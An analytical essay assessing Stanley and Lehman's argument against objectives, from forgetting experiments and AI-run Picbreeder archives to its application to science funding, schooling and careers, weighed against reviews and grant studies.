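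Some evidence suggests that structure matters in its own right. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. One of their examples is the function y = |x|. A network built by hand can store the slope of both arms in a single weight, k, and compute k|x|. If it is then trained only on positive values of x, first with a slope of 1.2 and then with the original slope of 1, the left arm changes with the right one and returns with it. Networks trained from scratch have no such link between the arms, and repeating this cycle corrupts their output for negative values of x.

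The evolved Picbreeder networks also forgot substantially less than trained copies that drew the same images. But this advantage holds only for changes that suit the network's structure. Lopsided examples, or too large a jump in slope, can break even the hand-built network. Lehman and Stanley have shown that good structure helps in two small domains, but this is far from showing that poor structure limits today's language models.

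### Creativity and new discoveries

On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley doubted that creativity was keeping pace with scale. He noted that AI systems had done very well in the Mathematical Olympiad, but asked where all the new mathematics was. AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026, which narrows his doubt. They solved problems that people had already posed and judged important, so their success does not show that a system can find questions worth asking.

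*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) defends a broader version of the doubt. Budd is a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, and Scarfe has interviewed Stanley several times for the program Machine Learning Street Talk. The essay dates from January, before most of the year's mathematical results. They argue that current systems often recognize good solutions but produce mediocre ones, and that when outside constraints make a system more creative, the understanding comes from those constraints. A proof checker could count as such a constraint, but it can only reject bad proofs, so something else still has to come up with a good one.

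Budd and Scarfe also read the skull paper as a kind of admission by Stanley that the way a representation develops explains creativity more deeply than the book's account of people freely following their interests. The criticism is friendly, but it changes the emphasis considerably, because dropping the objective would not be enough unless the searcher also understood the path that led to each discovery.

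The AI-run version of Picbreeder isolates the ability to explore without a target. Earle and colleagues scored each archive on how well its images matched the names of 1,824 common objects, how much the images varied in appearance, and how much their captions varied in meaning. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Who selected the images | Match to known objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
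|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI agents without personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Without personalities, the agents made more recognizable pictures than random selection did, but hardly more varied ones. With 1,000 personalities, they came close to the human scores and slightly passed them on variety of meaning. That slight lead is partly an illusion, because 10 to 20 percent of the images in those archives were noisy patterns that meant nothing to a human viewer. Earle and colleagues think these patterns caused errors in the models that wrote and compared the captions.

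Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model, performed worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Earle and colleagues used for the main experiments, because it was more prone to keep refining one kind of image. Google has since replaced both models, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to measure interesting variety than of what the best systems can do now. One result did support the 2025 hypothesis. Sakana AI reports that a skull evolved by the agents changed more smoothly under small adjustments than the one made by gradient descent, though less cleanly than the human-bred skull.

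AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, falls between the two positions. It uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps a varied pool of them, as a quality-diversity algorithm would, but scores every program against a goal its users set. It has found more efficient ways to perform certain calculations. Its design fits the narrow reading of Stanley and Lehman's argument, because a program that is not currently best can still lead to a better one. It does not support the broad reading, because the users know what they want and measure progress toward it throughout. In Lila Sciences' profile of Stanley's team, Sheppard describes such results as incremental or derivative and expects transformative creativity to need another breakthrough.

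### Stanley's team at Lila Sciences

Stanley now combines language models with open-ended search in his own work, rather than treating them as rivals. While at OpenAI, he and Lehman helped introduce a method in which a language model suggests changes to existing programs that are likely to be interesting, instead of the random changes that older evolutionary algorithms made. According to the Lila Sciences profile, his team of nine there combines language models with open-ended techniques because the models offer some guidance about where to look. One member, Joel Simon, is designing software that tracks the ideas a model has already suggested and prompts it for different ones. The search adds variety that the model lacks, but it relies on the model's sense of what is worth trying, which the model learned by minimizing a loss.

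The company also has an ambitious goal, "scientific superintelligence," meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across the sciences and runs experiments autonomously. Stanley considers open-ended search essential to that mission. His team's projects include searching for new mRNA medicines and for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics, and the team uses laboratory tests to determine whether its ideas work. David D'Ambrosio, a former doctoral student of Stanley's who is now on the team, says that a grounded goal helps to focus the research.

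## Whether the argument carries over to science funding, education and careers

In *The Trap of the Objective*, an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, Stanley recalls people at AI conferences asking whether they should rethink the objectives at their companies. He had not set out to criticize institutions, but after speaking to artists at the Rhode Island School of Design, he decided the idea mattered outside computer science. He and Lehman wrote the book for that wider audience, and several chapters deal with how funding agencies, schools and individuals choose what to try next.

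### The book's advice

Stanley and Lehman criticize science funding agencies for asking applicants what their research will deliver and for favoring proposals that reviewers agree on. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that the demand for deliverables kept him from proposing his most interesting ideas, because he couldn't say where they would lead. *Dr. Ken Stanley and the Myth of the Objective (Part II)* (2015), an article from UCF, his university at the time, reprints a passage in which he and Lehman say that asking for a hypothesis is much like asking for an objective.

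In passages that FoAM collected, Stanley and Lehman suggest that a unanimous vote may only mean that a proposal echoes the status quo, and that funders should sometimes reward disagreement instead. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 4 out of 5 each, and give another 5, 5, 1 and 1. The averages are 4 and 3, so an ordinary panel funds the first, even though no reviewer gave it top marks. Stanley and Lehman would want some of the money to go to the second, which divides the panel, though they don't propose funding only disputed work.

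Stanley and his co-author Joel Lehman want education officials to rely less on test scores. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Ken Stanley on Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley proposed that teachers regularly submit their methods and results to a group of fewer than a dozen other teachers. The group would pick out promising ideas, and the best would go to a central site where any teacher could borrow them. A minimal criterion would catch outright failure. When Rutt suggested letting anyone teach for a year, Stanley preferred to keep credentials. He regrets that the book has had little influence on education.

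They advise people to follow what seems interesting in their careers and to be ready to drop the original plan. They cite a study in which nearly two-thirds of adults credited serendipity with some part of their career choice. Rutt said he had changed jobs for less pay three times, once taking a 40 percent cut, and had never regretted it. Stanley agreed that always moving for more money is a deceptive rule, but he said that somebody who wants to get into graduate school shouldn't just do interesting things and hope.

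### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the book. Leonardo Trujillo (2015), writing in a journal on genetic programming, recommended it to both AI researchers and general readers. IEEE Spectrum's *Planning for greatness* (2016) described the claim and the story of Picbreeder. In *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, the mathematician Reuben Hersh (2015) welcomed the experiments as hard evidence for what scientists had long told their funders, that following curiosity can achieve more than pursuing a practical goal. His one reservation was that a result also needs to be important, either in practice or for how people understand the world. Stanley and Lehman distrust importance as a guide because the stepping stones to a great discovery may not look important when someone finds them.

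Harold de Vladar, an evolutionary biologist and artist, wrote the most critical of these reviews, for *Leonardo* (de Vladar, 2015). He tried to breed a flower on Picbreeder and gave up after more than two hundred clicks, so he accepts that the website illustrates the book's point. But he finds the step from a "very simple computational toy-model to big issues" one-sided and exaggerated, and the proposed remedies a bit simplistic. He also notes that the thesis is hard to argue against, since every achievement has stepping stones of some kind. Even so, he thinks Stanley and Lehman are largely right.

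### From mazes to institutions

Rutt put a sharper version of de Vladar's worry to Stanley, pointing out that simple methods for getting through a maze have long existed. In Trémaux's algorithm, for example, the traveler marks each path taken and turns back on reaching a junction for the second time, which guarantees a way out. Stanley replied that the maze is only a metaphor for problems where the searcher knows nothing about the space, which may have a million dimensions instead of two.

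The reply explains why he used a maze, but it weakens the experiments as evidence about policy. Funders and teachers know a lot about their fields. Stanley insists on this when he defends expert intuition, and he told O'Shaughnessy that a person's sense of what is interesting draws on everything they have learned. The robots in the 2011 experiments had no such knowledge, whether they were selected for novelty or for progress.

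The book also conflates two ways a measure can fail. Stanley and Lehman cite Campbell's law, which holds that people corrupt an indicator once decisions depend on it, and tell the story of a bounty on dead cobras in British India that led people to breed cobras. The breeders were cheating, and better auditing might have stopped them. Auditing would not help the robot in the maze, because its distance to the goal is measured accurately and following that measure still leads it into a dead end. Campbell's law is a good reason to be careful with test scores, but it is not evidence that education is deceptive in the way the maze is.

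### Planned successes

The Moon landing is an obvious counterexample, which kingcnut raises and answers in *Review Essay*, a mostly favorable piece that won an honorable mention in the 2026 book review contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten. NASA faced serious unknowns, kingcnut argues, but its engineers could break much of the work into separate problems. Nobody could have done that in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. Hersh likewise reads Stanley's claim as applying only to goals that are not already "within sight."

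In this defense, kingcnut replaces the book's definition of an ambitious goal without saying so. The book calls a goal ambitious if it is more than one stepping stone away. kingcnut's version depends on whether planners can see how to divide up the remaining work, even if there are many steps. When President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had put one astronaut into space, for about 15 minutes, and NASA had not yet decided how a crew would get down to the surface. The goal was ambitious by the book's definition, and people reached it by planning for it.

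Rutt made a similar point from his years in business, where he found it useful to plan a few steps ahead but no further. Stanley thinks that if someone had gathered the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago and told them to build a computer, they would have failed and also missed whatever they might otherwise have discovered, because nothing about the goal would have led them to electricity. Rutt added that by about 1940 the computer was only one to three steps away, and wartime demand for calculation gave people a reason to take those steps deliberately.

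The claim becomes circular unless somebody judges beforehand whether the steps to a goal are known. A funder could ask engineers to list the unsolved problems in a project and mark those for which they know no workable approach, then check years later whether projects with more of these marked problems did worse when managers steered them by measured progress. Stanley has made one judgment of this kind, naming curing cancer and creating AI as goals whose stepping stones nobody knows. Companies have since made progress by deliberately pursuing AI, which counts against his judgment about AI.

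Stated this way, the advice is to distrust measures of progress when nobody knows what the next steps are, which is sensible but less startling than the book's title. In an unsigned 2015 review on a University of York website, the reviewer interprets the book in roughly this way, as a call for more exploration in management, research and education. The reviewer points out that a search with too much exploration succeeds only by chance, while one with too little gets stuck.

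### Stories chosen from successes

Many of the book's examples outside computing are success stories. Johnny Depp wanted to be a musician before he tried acting. Nintendo sold playing cards, then tried taxis, short-stay hotels and instant rice before it had a hit with a toy hand. It nearly went bankrupt in the process, and the book leaves out companies that wandered in the same way and did go bankrupt. Some of the stories may also be untrue, as kingcnut notes about the one about cobras.

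Stanley answered the suspicion that he is celebrating luck by telling O'Shaughnessy that the people on Wikipedia's list of serendipitous discoveries tend to have strong track records. That would be odd if serendipity were random. His point is fair, but the list leaves out equally able people whose hunches did not lead to discoveries.

Where a story ends also affects what it seems to prove. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, which supports the book's argument. But as kingcnut notes, he could not purify it into a usable drug, and a team led by Howard Florey did much of that work. Florey's part in the story is good evidence for the value of having a goal.

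Rutt questioned the vacuum tube story too, since people have also built computers from gears and electromechanical relays. Stanley agreed that there are many routes to any invention, but said that nearly all of them would be counterintuitive, because otherwise the problem would not be hard. The relay fits his view, since engineers had developed it for the telegraph. But he deduced his general answer from his theory, so it is not historical evidence for the theory.

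### Many searches at once

In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley credit societies' progress in mathematics, art and technology partly to "diverse and conflicting individual objectives." This is another difficulty for their argument, because it supports varying goals more than giving them up. A thousand laboratories that each pursued a different narrow target would together form a search with no overall objective.

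Stanley could reply that an agency pushes laboratories toward the same targets when it ranks every proposal by the same standard, so research stays varied only if the agency loosens its criteria. This reply is inferred from his complaint about consensus, not taken from his writing. It is a good argument for having several funders with different tastes, or for letting a single enthusiastic reviewer approve a grant, but it doesn't require any scientist to work without a goal.

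This objection applies most strongly to the advice on careers. A dead end on Picbreeder did little harm, because anyone could return to an earlier image, but a person who spends ten years on an interest that leads nowhere can't return to the point where they chose it. Society may benefit when many people take such risks, even if most of them end up worse off, so a policy that suits a funder can be bad advice for an individual. Stanley partly accepts this, saying that nobody is obliged to take risks and that some people will want to build up a cushion first.

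### Accountability and cost

Governments must justify public spending, and a measurable target gives taxpayers something to check. Stanley thinks this concern for accountability has gone too far. He told UCF that people treat objectives as "a security blanket that will protect us from risk." On The Jim Rutt Show, he argued that anyone can see whether a number has gone up, so institutions that decide by numbers waste the judgment that experts have spent years acquiring. According to kingcnut, he and Lehman respond to the worry that looser rules would let in junk science by saying that experts in most fields already know what junk is.

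They are probably right about junk, but screening it out is the easier part of a funder's job. The funder will still have more respectable proposals than money, and must choose among them by some idea of what is interesting. Outsiders can't easily check that choice, so a panel could favor its friends and claim to be judging by taste. Campbell's law also applies when teachers rate each other, because teachers who depend on each other's ratings have a reason to trade favors.

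Stanley has also proposed a journal whose reviewers may discuss an idea but not its results, so that they can't reject a paper for failing to beat the best score. Reviewers would have to explain what interests them, and others could at least argue with their reasons. But they also couldn't point out that the results don't support the idea, so the format suits early proposals better than completed research.

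Another objection is that people lack the time and resources to try every stepping stone. *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”*, on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, raises this objection and compares the search for novelty to a monkey at a typewriter, which will eventually produce masterpieces that nobody has time to find. Stanley replies to such comparisons that following an informed interest is the opposite of acting at random. His reply addresses the charge of randomness but not the shortage of time and resources.

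Stanley is more cautious about budgets than the book's tone suggests. He told Rutt that searching without an objective makes sense only for people who can accept finding nothing, and Rutt added that it suits fields where experiments are cheap and can run in parallel. He accepted in his conversation with O'Shaughnessy that some grants should go to safe, modest projects, and asked only that funders also support some work without knowing where it will lead. O'Shaughnessy asks his own staff to spend 30 percent of their time on whatever interests them. Few people would object to such a rule in principle, and the main disagreement is over how large the share should be.

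### Evidence from schools and grants

Stanley and Lehman's example for schools is Finland, which gives teachers a lot of freedom and doesn't impose standardized tests. They cite a study of why Finland did well in PISA, which is itself an international standardized test, so their case against test scores relies partly on test scores. They could reply that testing a sample of pupils to compare countries is different from rewarding and punishing schools by their results. But Finland is only one country, and it differs from others in many other ways, so its example can't show what abolishing tests would do elsewhere. Its PISA scores have also fallen since the study.

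Stanley tried a related idea with Maven, a social network he co-founded that opened to the public in 2024. It had no likes or follower counts and showed people posts that matched their interests. Without a similar network that kept likes for comparison, no one could tell from Maven whether removing them leads to more interesting conversations.

Research funding offers better evidence. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The US National Institutes of Health typically gave shorter grants for specified projects and was less forgiving of failure. The economists followed 73 scientists the institute appointed in the mid-1990s and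 393 other scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the two groups so that their prior records were similar.

They estimated that the institute's support led scientists to publish 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers among the most-cited 1 percent. The institute's scientists also published 35 percent more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect both successes and failures to increase if freedom led people to take bigger risks, and Stanley describes the same trade-off.

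However, nobody assigned the scientists at random, and the institute may have spotted promise that their earlier records did not show. It also gave them prestige and generous funding, so the effect of freedom is hard to isolate. All of them were already highly successful, so the study provides little evidence of how an average laboratory would use the same freedom. The study supports patience and tolerance of failure, which Stanley and Lehman also want, but it doesn't test whether scientists do better without an objective, because these scientists could still pursue goals, even very ambitious ones.

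A later experiment bears on whether experts can be trusted to choose what is interesting. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly matched 142 researchers with 150 medical research proposals and collected 2,130 evaluations. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. This supports the complaint that ordinary review discourages new ideas, but it also raises doubts about Stanley's remedy, which relies on the intuition of experts like these. The study did not track which proposals would have succeeded, so the reviewers may sometimes have been right. A funder could find out by setting aside part of its budget for proposals that divide its reviewers, choosing among them by lottery, and comparing the results with those of proposals that every reviewer approved.
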